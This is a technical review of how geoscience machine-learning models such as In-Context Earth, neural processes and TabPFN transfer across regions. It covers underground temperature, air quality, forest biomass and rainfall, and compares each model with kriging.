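In *Thermal Earth Model for the Conterminous United States*, Aljubran and Horne (2024) collected 400,134 borehole temperatures and trained a graph neural network called the Stanford Thermal Model. It predicts the temperature at a point partly from the measured temperatures of the point's five nearest neighbours. Its other inputs include gravity, magnetism, radioactivity and seismic measurements. They also trained it to approximately obey the law of heat conduction.

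Aljubran and Horne's preprint reported an error of 4.8 °C. In the published version, the error is 6.4 °C with the physical laws and 4.8 °C without them. They kept the physical laws because the model without them did not generalise well across the country, even though it matched the test data more closely. In-Context Earth is 1.7 °C more accurate than the published model, but hardly more accurate than the version without physical laws.

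The tests also differ in difficulty. Aljubran and Horne held out cubic blocks with sides of 10 km, while O'Malley and colleagues held out a random tenth of the measurements. The random split left roughly 360,000 readings for context. If boreholes were evenly spaced, the forty readings nearest a held-out point would lie within about 17 km, but boreholes cluster, so they are usually much closer. A block split is harder because it removes some of these nearby readings.

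The other competitor relies on AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises satellite and other surface data for each location as 64 numbers. In *Subsurface Property Mapping Using Google AlphaEarth Foundations*, Nakata, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict underground temperature from those numbers. O'Malley and colleagues list its mean absolute error as 6.0 °C, but Nakata and colleagues give that figure as the root mean squared error, which is never smaller and usually larger. If the errors are normally distributed, the mean absolute error is about 80 per cent of that figure, or 4.8 °C. Nakata and colleagues warn that their random split probably overstates how well the method generalises.

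After this correction, In-Context Earth, kriging, the Stanford model without physics and the AlphaEarth network all have errors between 4.7 and 5.1 °C. Because these methods use very different inputs, their similar accuracy suggests that noise in the American measurements accounts for much of the error, and that a better prior could reduce it only slightly on this test.

### Readings from the target's own well

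O'Malley and colleagues never put the target measurement itself into the context set. Other readings from the same well could still reveal its value, but the researchers point out that more than 95 per cent of the US wells in their data have only one temperature reading, which addresses this concern well for the US.

The same argument does not work abroad. Holgate and Gerner's database averages about three records per well. At most 5,512 wells can have only one record, so at least 68 per cent of the records must come from wells with more than one. Some records give only a temperature gradient, so the share among usable temperatures may be slightly different. In Alberta, Jones and colleagues had about two temperatures per well, although the newer dataset may have a different average.

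It is unclear whether the context sets included other readings from the same well. O'Malley and colleagues write that the foreign context sets exclude "the location where the prediction will be made", which could mean the whole well or only the target point. Elsewhere, they say that a test excluding only the target measurement is similar to their tests on other continents, which suggests that the context sets could include the well's other readings.

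The results with one reading would be the most affected, because the team presumably draws that reading from the two nearest, and another reading from the same well has a horizontal distance of zero. An Australian error of 7.5 °C with a single reading is impressive if the reading comes from another well 20 km away, but much less so if it comes from higher up the same well.

The model's worst prediction in the UK was 72 °C at a depth of 1,590 metres, where the recorded temperature was 155 °C. O'Malley and colleagues argue that the record is wrong, since an instrument took it during drilling and a more reliable one measured 73 °C slightly deeper in the same well. They are probably right, but if the 73 °C reading was in the context set, it doesn't independently confirm the prediction. Even then, the model would have done well to give little weight to a reading of 150 °C from the same well.

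O'Malley and colleagues checked for leakage by combining the data from all four countries and retraining the model on three splits, each of which held out about a tenth of the measurements.

| What the split holds out | Source of the context readings | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Random measurements | Training data | 3.9 °C |
| Whole boreholes | Training data, so never the target's borehole | 4.2 °C |
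| Whole blocks of 1° by 1° | Other held-out measurements | 4.9 °C |

They conclude that the choice of split does not substantially change performance. But the average could easily hide a large change in Australia, because Australian records make up at most about 4 per cent of the combined data. If the Australian error doubled from 6.2 to 12.4 °C, the overall error would rise by only 0.25 °C.

The increase from 3.9 to 4.2 °C may also be less reassuring than it looks. Holding out whole boreholes should make little difference to wells with one measurement, so most of the increase should come from the others. If those account for a tenth of the test measurements, their error must have risen by about 3 °C. (A tenth is a guess, and chance differences between the test sets could also explain the increase.)

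The block split is stricter about training data but less strict about context, from which it excludes only the target measurement. A block measures about 111 by 85 km at the latitude of Kansas, so the training data can still include boreholes in the same basin just across the block's edge. All three splits mix the four countries in training, so none tests transfer to a new country. Their errors also cannot be compared directly with the US error of 4.7 °C, because adding Alberta's easier measurements lowers the average.

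### Removing the context and the local coordinates

O'Malley and colleagues also trained four versions of the model, each building on the one before, with the same network size and training settings. The first receives only the query's position, depth and elevation. The second adds the twenty readings, the third centres and rotates the coordinates, and the fourth replaces a single wave frequency with sixteen. They report that the error on unseen continents can be nearly ten times as large without the added features, as it was in Australia.

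The foreign results did not come from a learned map of temperatures by location. The first version could learn such a map, but it was of little use abroad, as expected for coordinates that never appeared in training. The experiment also shows that the context set and the coordinate changes, taken together, are essential. It does not show how much each change would help alone, because the team added the changes in a fixed order and trained each version once.

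For comparison, *The Transparent Earth* (Mazumder, Santos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a transformer trained on eight kinds of data from around the world, including the direction of stress in the crust, the type of sedimentary basin and the temperature of the mantle. The model can condition on any mixture of these observations, but each one comes with its actual latitude and longitude.

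In the paper's own tests, conditioning on more observations reduced the error in stress direction by more than a factor of three. For the direction of strain along India's borders, a model trained on all eight kinds of data improved steadily as observations were added, while the error of a model trained only on strain rose and fell with no clear pattern. More varied training data seems to have taught the model to use its context better, although this is only one local example.

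The original version of the Transparent Earth had no borehole temperatures. O'Malley and colleagues added the American ones, retrained the model, and found errors of 15 °C in Alberta, 30 °C in Australia and 9 °C in the UK. The Australian and UK errors are close to kriging's, which is consistent with both methods predicting temperatures abroad largely from American patterns. The results also suggest that absolute coordinates hurt transfer, but the two transformers differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of coordinates, and the description does not specify which local readings the Transparent Earth received.

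### What the probes found

O'Malley and colleagues argue that In-Context Earth has learned something about geology, and cite its internal representations as evidence. They trained linear probes on the query's internal vector from the last transformer layer to predict 80 properties from the Stanford dataset, such as crustal thickness and uranium concentration. The model had never received most of these properties as inputs.

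To check whether the probes were only recovering the model's inputs, the team first predicted each property from the query's position, depth and elevation, summaries of the context readings and their distances, and the model's temperature prediction. Adding the internal vector improved the predictions for 73 of the 80 properties. This control is useful, but because the baseline was linear, the improvement could come from nonlinear combinations of the same inputs, which the internal vector would contain even in a network with random weights.

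The more ambitious intervention experiment covers 39 properties for which there is a physical reason to expect hotter or cooler rock as the property increases. More uranium should mean hotter rock because its decay releases heat, while O'Malley and colleagues expect a thicker crust to mean cooler rock. For each property, they shifted the internal vector in the direction that the probe associates with more of it, and recorded whether the predicted temperature rose or fell. The temperature change matched the physical expectation for 37 of the 39 properties, compared with 26 for the version without context or local coordinates. Guessing would match 19 or 20.

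The gap between 37 and 26 is large, but the experiment has a weakness that the count does not reveal. O'Malley and colleagues change the vector after the last transformer layer, and the only step left is a linear layer that turns it into scores for the temperature thresholds. If h is the vector, d the direction of the shift, α its size and W the weights of the linear layer, the scores change as follows:

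W(h + αd) + b = (Wh + b) + αWd

The change, αWd, depends only on how the probe's direction lines up with the output weights. The network does no later computation that could use its estimate of, say, crustal thickness.

A correlation with temperature would then be enough to produce the right sign. Suppose the vector contains a good estimate of temperature but no information about uranium, and that uranium-rich areas in the US tend to be hotter. The probe will then predict uranium from the temperature estimate. Shifting the vector towards more uranium would also shift it towards a higher temperature, so the predicted temperature would rise and the result would count as correct.

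This could also explain why the version without context did worse, even though its probes often predicted the properties more accurately. That version has access to each query's location, and many geological properties vary smoothly over the map. Its probes can therefore predict uranium from location, so shifting along their directions has no consistent effect on temperature. In-Context Earth doesn't have access to the location, so its probes must rely more on the temperature pattern.

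The controlled probes do not settle this, because the team used them to measure predictive accuracy, not to choose the directions of the shifts. Shifting the vector in an earlier layer would be a better test, because the remaining layers could then combine the altered estimate with the readings. The 39 properties are also related to one another, so the 37 successes are not independent pieces of evidence. They all come from American data, so they are not evidence of whether the same representations work in Australia.

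### Three regions of unequal difficulty

The model's error in Alberta is less than half its error in the US. A model trained on US boreholes is unlikely to have learned Canadian geology better than US geology, so the Alberta data must be easier to predict.

Part of the reason is probably how the Alberta Geological Survey prepared the readings. Drilling fluid disturbs the temperature in a well, so raw readings need correcting. In *Subsurface Temperature Model of Alberta*, Brinsky, Singh and colleagues (2022) applied a correction calibrated for the province, then used a statistical procedure to remove outliers. This makes the remaining readings more consistent, and so easier to predict from one another. The Survey also prepared the data for a model that covers only depths below 1,000 metres, a narrower range than in the American data.

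The other two datasets are messier. About 10 per cent of the UK readings come from instruments that measured during drilling. Many Australian temperatures are rounded to the nearest 5 or 10 °C, and rounding to the nearest 10 °C adds an average error of 2.5 °C. O'Malley and colleagues kept doubtful readings in the test data to avoid selectively removing cases where the model did badly.

The most extreme errors in Australia and the UK involve suspect records. The worst in Australia is for a reading of 242 °C where the model predicted 126.5 °C, but according to the database, the reading may have been assigned rather than measured. These records hardly affect the average errors. An error of 115.5 °C among about 17,000 records adds less than 0.01 °C to the mean. If all 16 Australian records with flagged depth errors were wrong by 100 °C, they would together add about 0.09 °C.

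We can't tell whether an error of 6.2 °C in Australia or 2.2 °C in Alberta is good without a well-fitted local method for comparison. Both errors are still low enough to be useful in practice, provided that the context readings are no closer than they would be in a real project.

The team used the same random seed for all four versions of the model, so their results do not show how much the errors depend on the starting weights. The 22 °C difference from kriging is far too large to be due to chance in training. The American difference of 0.4 °C is about the size of the unexplained variation in the UK results, and retraining with several seeds would show whether it is reliable. The results would still cover only three regions, one of which, Alberta, borders Montana.

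### Calibration abroad

In the US, the model's predicted uncertainty is accurate on average. For each test reading, O'Malley and colleagues record the probability that the model gave to a temperature at or below the true one. If the model is well calibrated, 10 per cent of these values fall below 0.1, 50 per cent below 0.5, and so on. The largest departure from this pattern, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the model's distributions with normal ones more than doubles this statistic, so letting the model predict lopsided or heavy-tailed distributions seems worthwhile.

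They also compared predictions by their average distance from the context readings, using bands of under 5 km, 5 to 20 km, and over 20 km. In every band, the model's distributions matched the observed errors more closely than the normal distributions did. This check is useful, but they didn't report the same breakdown for the three foreign regions.

The 2.5-point figure comes from the US data. For the other regions, O'Malley and colleagues plot the model's 95 per cent ranges but do not give the same statistic or the share of readings that fell within each range. The ranges vary with the local data, which is an advantage over kriging with a fixed variogram. In each region's worst case, the range is 36 °C wide in the UK, 59 °C in Alberta and 116 °C in Australia.

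However, the model learned from American boreholes how noisy readings are, and foreign readings have different noise. Its uncertainty estimates might well be too wide in Alberta, where its errors are half as large, and too narrow elsewhere. A driller would need to know which is true at a given site before deciding whether the rock is hot enough to be worth reaching.

### Could the model be recognising American regions?

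The results on other continents show that the network uses its context set and is not recalling values it memorised by location. It may still be using the readings to recognise the most similar American region and recalling what it learned there.

Alberta's sedimentary rocks might be similar enough to those of Montana or North Dakota for the model to transfer. O'Malley and colleagues counter that the foreign regions have fundamentally different rock layers and tectonic histories, and they consider Australia an especially strict test. But the model receives no information about why rock is hot. Radioactive basement rock in Australia and thin crust in Nevada could produce similar temperatures at similar depths, in which case the same learned response would work for both.

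American boreholes also cover a very wide range of conditions. Corrected temperatures in the published Stanford dataset run from near zero to 360 °C, while the doubtful Australian reading of 242 °C is the second hottest in that country's data. US surface heat flow varies from almost nothing to extreme values at Yellowstone. The temperature fields of Australia, Alberta and the UK may therefore lie mostly within the American range, even though the places are new. In that case, a specialised solution like that of Goddard and colleagues' narrow-cap transformers would be enough for transfer.

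O'Malley and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the model's performance depends on how representative its training temperatures are and that some regions could still confound it. Retraining the model without the American provinces that most resemble Australia's hot basins would test this dependence and require no new boreholes.

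## Does conditioning transfer in air quality, weather, forest and other spatial data?

Researchers who forecast air pollution or map forests face much the same problem as drillers, because they have measurements at some places and need values at others. In-context models now exist for both tasks. In most studies, researchers train and test these models within a single region, which measures interpolation. Only a few studies test a trained model in another region, and these rarely include a comparison with a simple method that uses the same local data.

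### Air quality in two Chinese regions

In *Graph In-Context Operator Networks for Generalizable Spatiotemporal Prediction*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 228 monitoring stations in and around Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, then tested it on 127 stations in the Yangtze River Delta. Each observation in the context set is a past episode that pairs 24 hours of readings from every station (the input) with the readings a fixed number of hours later (the measured value). The query is the most recent 24 hours of readings. The network receives the distances and directions between stations but no map coordinates, so it can't look up a location.

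The forecasting gap varied from 1 to 24 hours during training, and the network had to infer it from the examples. Wu and colleagues compared this in-context network with ordinary ones, each trained for a single gap without examples. In the home region, the ordinary networks were better at 1 and 4 hours ahead, but the in-context network was better at 12 and 24 hours once it had enough examples.

The transfer test used forecasts 24 hours ahead. The network transferred from the Beijing region did worse than an in-context network trained in the delta. Wu and colleagues call the gap "moderate" for fine particles and "minimal" for ozone. With enough examples, the transferred network forecast ozone better than an ordinary network trained in the delta.

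The ozone result is weaker evidence of local learning than it looks. Ozone forms in sunlight, so its level follows a daily cycle, and a network will forecast it badly without information on whether the target is this afternoon or tomorrow morning. A single example supplies that information. In the home region, the ozone error fell sharply with the first example and then levelled off, as we would expect if the examples mainly served to identify the forecast time. For fine particles, the error in the home region kept falling with more examples. But the transferred network's error stayed roughly stable in the delta, so more local history apparently did not close the performance gap there.

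The ordinary networks were also a weak baseline. They saw each training sample about 24 times as often as the in-context network did, and their error on unseen data began to rise during training. Wu and colleagues still compared all the networks after 90,000 steps. Stopping the ordinary networks earlier would have made them more accurate and might have changed the ozone result.

The delta also supplied far more than sparse local data. The program searched an archive covering 2016 to 2022 for examples that resembled the current conditions. A hundred examples contain up to 317,500 hourly station records, compared with In-Context Earth's twenty boreholes. A forecaster with such an archive could simply average what followed the most similar past episodes. Wu and colleagues do not report this baseline, which is close to the copying method that beat several pretrained models on chaotic systems.

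They also tested forecasts 48 hours ahead, twice the longest gap in training. A network trained with up to five context examples generally improved when given more, up to a hundred, while networks trained with only one or two got slightly worse when given many. The ordinary network in this comparison was trained to forecast 24 hours ahead, and its input did not indicate that the gap had doubled.

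### Forest biomass within a region

Young and Keshav's *Calibrated Probabilistic Interpolation for GEDI Biomass* (2026), an earlier version of their Guaviare study, covers five regions and also tests models trained in one region on another. The measurements come from GEDI, a NASA laser instrument on the International Space Station that estimates the biomass of forest patches 25 metres across. The patches lie along widely spaced tracks, so most of the forest is unmeasured. At every point, measured or not, the model also receives a summary of satellite images.

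Within each region, conditioning on nearby measurements added little accuracy. Young and Keshav compared their neural process with XGBoost, a tree-based method that doesn't use a context set, and the two never differed in R² by more than 0.015. The neural process scored higher in Maine, South Tyrol and Guaviare, and XGBoost scored higher in Hokkaido and in Tolima, Colombia.

Kriging results from Guaviare suggest the same thing. The researchers fitted a random forest to the satellite data and then kriged its errors. R² was 0.723 with kriging and 0.724 without it, so the errors at nearby points contained almost no usable information about the error at the query. The neural process scored 0.747, but each method's score varied by about 0.04 between data splits.

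The neural process had much better calibrated uncertainty than the tree-based methods, but kriging matched it. The shares of true values within one, two and three standard deviations differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between the neural process and kriging. The neural process was three to six times faster, which matters for mapping a whole continent but is not evidence of a better prior.

### Forest biomass between regions

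Young and Keshav then trained a model in each of four regions and tested it in the other three. The table gives R² on a logarithmic scale for four of these transfers. As before, a negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Trained in | Tested in | Neural process | XGBoost | Neural process trained in the test region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Tyrol | Hokkaido | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
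| Maine | South Tyrol | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Maine | Tolima | −0.19 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| Tolima | Maine | −1.02 | −3.05 | 0.58 |

Transfer worked fairly well between the mountain forests of South Tyrol and the cool forests of Hokkaido. It failed in both directions between temperate Maine and tropical Tolima. Young and Keshav attribute the failures to a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs, because the same satellite signal corresponds to different amounts of biomass in temperate and tropical forests.

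A context set of local biomass measurements should help with this kind of change, but it is unclear how many local measurements the model received in these tests. If the tests followed the training procedure, the context set held 30 to 70 per cent of the measurements in each tile (a square about 11 km across), or roughly 190 to 430 measurements for a typical tile in Tolima. In that case, the model failed despite plenty of local evidence. If the context sets held no local measurements, the experiment did not test in-context conditioning.

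A likely reason for the failure is that each model trained on a single region of at most a hundred tiles. The relation between satellite data and biomass was probably similar across those tiles, so the network could store it in its weights and gained little from inferring it from the context. Transformers trained on a narrow range of tasks learn a similar specialised solution.

The coordinates may also have hurt transfer. The model receives latitude and longitude rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across its training region. If Young and Keshav kept that scaling during transfer, a model from Maine would see latitudes of about −40 in Tolima. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (Mohseni, Duffield and Wong, 2026) presents neural processes that avoid this problem. They are translation equivariant, so shifting all the observations and queries by the same amount leaves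 the predictions at the shifted queries unchanged. They also handle irregularly spaced observations directly, and their computation grows linearly with the number of observations, whereas that of full attention grows quadratically. Translation equivariance stops a model from relying on absolute position, but it doesn't correct for differences between Maine and Tolima in how satellite data relate to biomass.

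Young and Keshav emphasise that the neural process failed more safely than XGBoost. Its one-standard-deviation range contained more of the true values than XGBoost's did in all twelve transfers. From Maine to Tolima, though, it contained only 29 per cent of them, against 15 per cent for XGBoost and a target of 68 per cent. The neural process's errors there were about three times as large as its stated uncertainty implied, so anyone using the map would still have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

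Fine-tuning on ten tiles from the new region recovered much of the lost accuracy. R² rose from −0.19 to 0.40 for the model trained in Maine and tested in Tolima, and from −1.02 to 0.31 in the other direction. But fine-tuning is not in-context conditioning, and ten tiles contain a lot of data, about 8,000 measurements in Tolima and 30,000 in Maine. Young and Keshav do not report the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on the same ten tiles, so we can't tell how much the training in the original region contributed.

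### A year without measurements

Young and Keshav (2026) tested transfer across time in a follow-up, *Neural Processes Maintain Calibrated Biomass Estimates Across Spatiotemporal Gaps and Disturbance*. They trained on measurements from 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023, and predicted biomass in 2021 with context sets drawn only from the other years. The model still received satellite data from 2021, which could show that a forest had been cleared. They trained a separate model for each of three regions, so none of these results involves transfer between regions.

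They also grouped the test tiles by how far biomass in 2021 fell below the average of the surrounding years. The table gives R² for stable tiles, where the shortfall was under 10 per cent, and disturbed tiles, where it was over 30 per cent.

| Region | Tiles | Neural process | XGBoost | Quantile random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaviare, Colombia | Stable | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Guaviare, Colombia | Disturbed | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
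| Queensland, Australia | Stable | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Queensland, Australia | Disturbed | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Ucayali, Peru | Stable | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Ucayali, Peru | Disturbed | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.17 |

In the two rainforest regions, the neural process outperformed XGBoost by more where the forest had changed most. Young and Keshav suggest that the model benefits from seeing measurements from before and after the disturbance. This is plausible, and it would mean that the model is interpolating in time. A government that wanted to measure clearing as it happened would not have the later measurements, so it should expect a smaller benefit. Even with the later measurements, all three methods overestimated biomass in the disturbed parts of Ucayali, though the neural process did so least.

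The neural process's advantage also depends on the metric. Across all of Ucayali, it had the higher R² on the logarithmic scale, but XGBoost had a slightly lower error in tonnes per hectare.

### Kriging against pretrained models

The biomass studies include kriging in only one region. The contests that Castruccio re-entered offer a much broader comparison, covering rainfall in Switzerland, radiation in Germany, satellite measurements of land temperature, and many simulated fields. Kriging or a Gaussian process was the best new entry on most of the leaderboards.

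The new entries included a neural process that predicts each point from its nearest observations, but it was not the best new entry on any leaderboard. Castruccio trained it on each contest's own data, so this result concerns interpolation. TabPFN and TabICL are a better test of outside knowledge, because they receive the contest's observations only as a context set. A version of TabPFN was the best new entry on one leaderboard, for a smooth simulated field with noisy values. Its error there was 0.03 per cent above the original winner's, compared with 0.05 per cent for the best Gaussian process or kriging entry.

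Kriging's advantage depends strongly on the field. The table compares each group's lowest error with that of the best original entry. The last column covers every other kind of method except simple baselines, so no neural process or pretrained model had a lower error than the one shown.

| Field | Best kriging or Gaussian process | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, no noise | +0.4% | +105% |
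| Same smoothness and range, with noise | +0.02% | +0.5% |
| Rough, no noise | +0.25% | +0.26% |
| Strongly non-Gaussian | +0.65% | +23% |
| Satellite land temperature | −0.7% | −8.7% |

In a smooth field without noise, the neighbouring values determine the missing one almost exactly. Kriging's error is then tiny, and even a small approximation error can make a network's error twice as large. Noise adds error that no method can remove, which hides such differences. Borehole temperatures are noisy, so the small difference between In-Context Earth and kriging in the US is unsurprising.

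The non-Gaussian result is more surprising, because flexible methods should gain most where kriging's assumptions fail. Castruccio attributes it to nearly all the test points in the simulated contests being close to observations, where those assumptions hardly matter.

A kriging prediction can also be an input to a learned model. For the simulated fields with two variables, Castruccio let the other methods use a kriged estimate of the second variable when predicting the first. TabPFN was still not the best new entry on any of these leaderboards. The clearest gain came from kriging with the second variable, which beat the original winner on one leaderboard by 2.0 per cent.

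The German radiation contest shows how a learned prior can outweigh local evidence. It simulated an accident that raised the readings at nine stations, but contestants saw only two of them. TabPFN never predicted more than about a fifth of the dose at the seven hidden stations, and stayed close to the normal background everywhere. It would still have placed second, because the contest scored mean absolute error and the other 801 hidden stations had normal readings, but its map would have been nearly useless to an emergency service. The best Gaussian process spread the two high readings over their surroundings and predicted doses of the right size. Its overall error was only slightly lower than TabPFN's, and chance could explain the difference.

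### Far from the observations

The satellite temperature contest is the only one with real data in which many test points lie far from any observation. Points more than seven grid cells inside a cloud gap were a fifth of the total but accounted for about two fifths of the squared error. Kriging with a constant mean became much less accurate there. TabICL and kriging with a trend lost less accuracy, and a graph network that passes observed values from neighbour to neighbour did best.

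The contest also included a simulated map with the same gaps, whose temperatures followed a simple Gaussian process. Deep inside those gaps, eight of Castruccio's entries came within 5 per cent of the best, compared with one on the real map, so distance from the data alone does not explain why the methods' results differed. TabICL fell from second among the new entries to sixth on the simulated leaderboard when the published entries are included, and methods that assume a simple covariance took the lead. A different prior helps far from the data only if it describes the field better than kriging's prior does.

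TabICL also predicted much better when given the pixels nearest each query than when given a random sample. With the nearest pixels, its error was 3.1 per cent lower than that of the best original entry, a difference well within the range of chance.

An analyst would have struggled to choose the right method in advance. Castruccio tuned every method on artificial gaps shaped like the real clouds, but the errors on these gaps were typically 21 per cent lower than on the real test. An analyst who relied on them would have chosen a form of kriging that would have placed third on the real test.

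### Rain over the Alps

Castruccio's own trial contest used daily rainfall over the Alps. For each wet day, the methods received the rainfall in a sparse set of grid cells and predicted the rest. They could also train on an archive of complete rainfall maps, up to 30 years long and ending in 2019. The test days came from 2021 to 2025.

The main alternative to kriging was a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. In this report's terms, each day is a task and the observed cells are the context set. A longer archive therefore adds training tasks, but they all come from the same mountains.

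With three years of past maps, the diffusion model was less accurate than kriging with a covariance learned from the same maps. With ten years or more, its predicted range of possible rainfall was clearly better than kriging's almost everywhere, though its best estimate was still worse at the lower density of observed cells. With thirty years, its best estimate was also better at both densities. Rain is hard for kriging to represent because many places have none on a given day and a few have a great deal. A network can learn this pattern from the past maps, along with how the mountains shape it.

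Models trained on other regions predicted a modestly better distribution than kriging fitted to a single day's observations, but their best guesses were worse. Like kriging, TabICL received a single day's observations and no archive. It also predicted a better distribution than kriging, but its best guess was no better.

Castruccio thinks the field lacks variety more than data. Thirty years provide about 11,000 days, but the same mountains and climate shape all of them. New days in the Alps therefore resemble new tasks from the training distribution, while moving to another region can change the distribution.

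### When does outside training help?

A small calculation shows why distance from the observations matters so much. Suppose a local method such as kriging has a typical error of 1 °C close to the readings and 5 °C far from them. A model trained elsewhere also makes a prediction. Its error is independent of the local method's, and we believe it is typically about 5 °C. We combine the two predictions using the weights that would be best if this belief were right. The table shows the typical error of the combined prediction.

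| Prediction | Close to the readings | Far from the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Local method alone | 1.0 °C | 5.0 °C |
| Combined, if the outside model's error is 5 °C | 0.98 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Combined, if the outside model's error is 15 °C | 1.1 °C | 7.9 °C |

Close to the readings, an outside model makes little difference to the predictions, whether it is good or bad. Most of the old contests were in this situation, so a prior learned elsewhere could add almost nothing to kriging. Far from the readings, an outside model can reduce the error a good deal, but only if it is about as reliable as we believe. The Maine model was much less reliable in Tolima than its stated uncertainty suggested, so combining it with a local method would probably have made the predictions worse.

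Other measurements at the query point can also make outside training unnecessary. The biomass models receive satellite data at every point, and a method without a context set did almost as well within each region. Underground temperature has no equally informative surface measurement, so a learned prior can help more there.

The variety of the training data may matter even more. The Alpine archive has thousands of days from one region, and each biomass model trained on one small square of forest. In-Context Earth trained on a single set of measurements, but they came from basins and mountain ranges across a country, with many different relations between depth and temperature. Training on such data more strongly favors inferring the local relation from the context set, which could explain why In-Context Earth seems to have transferred better than the biomass models.
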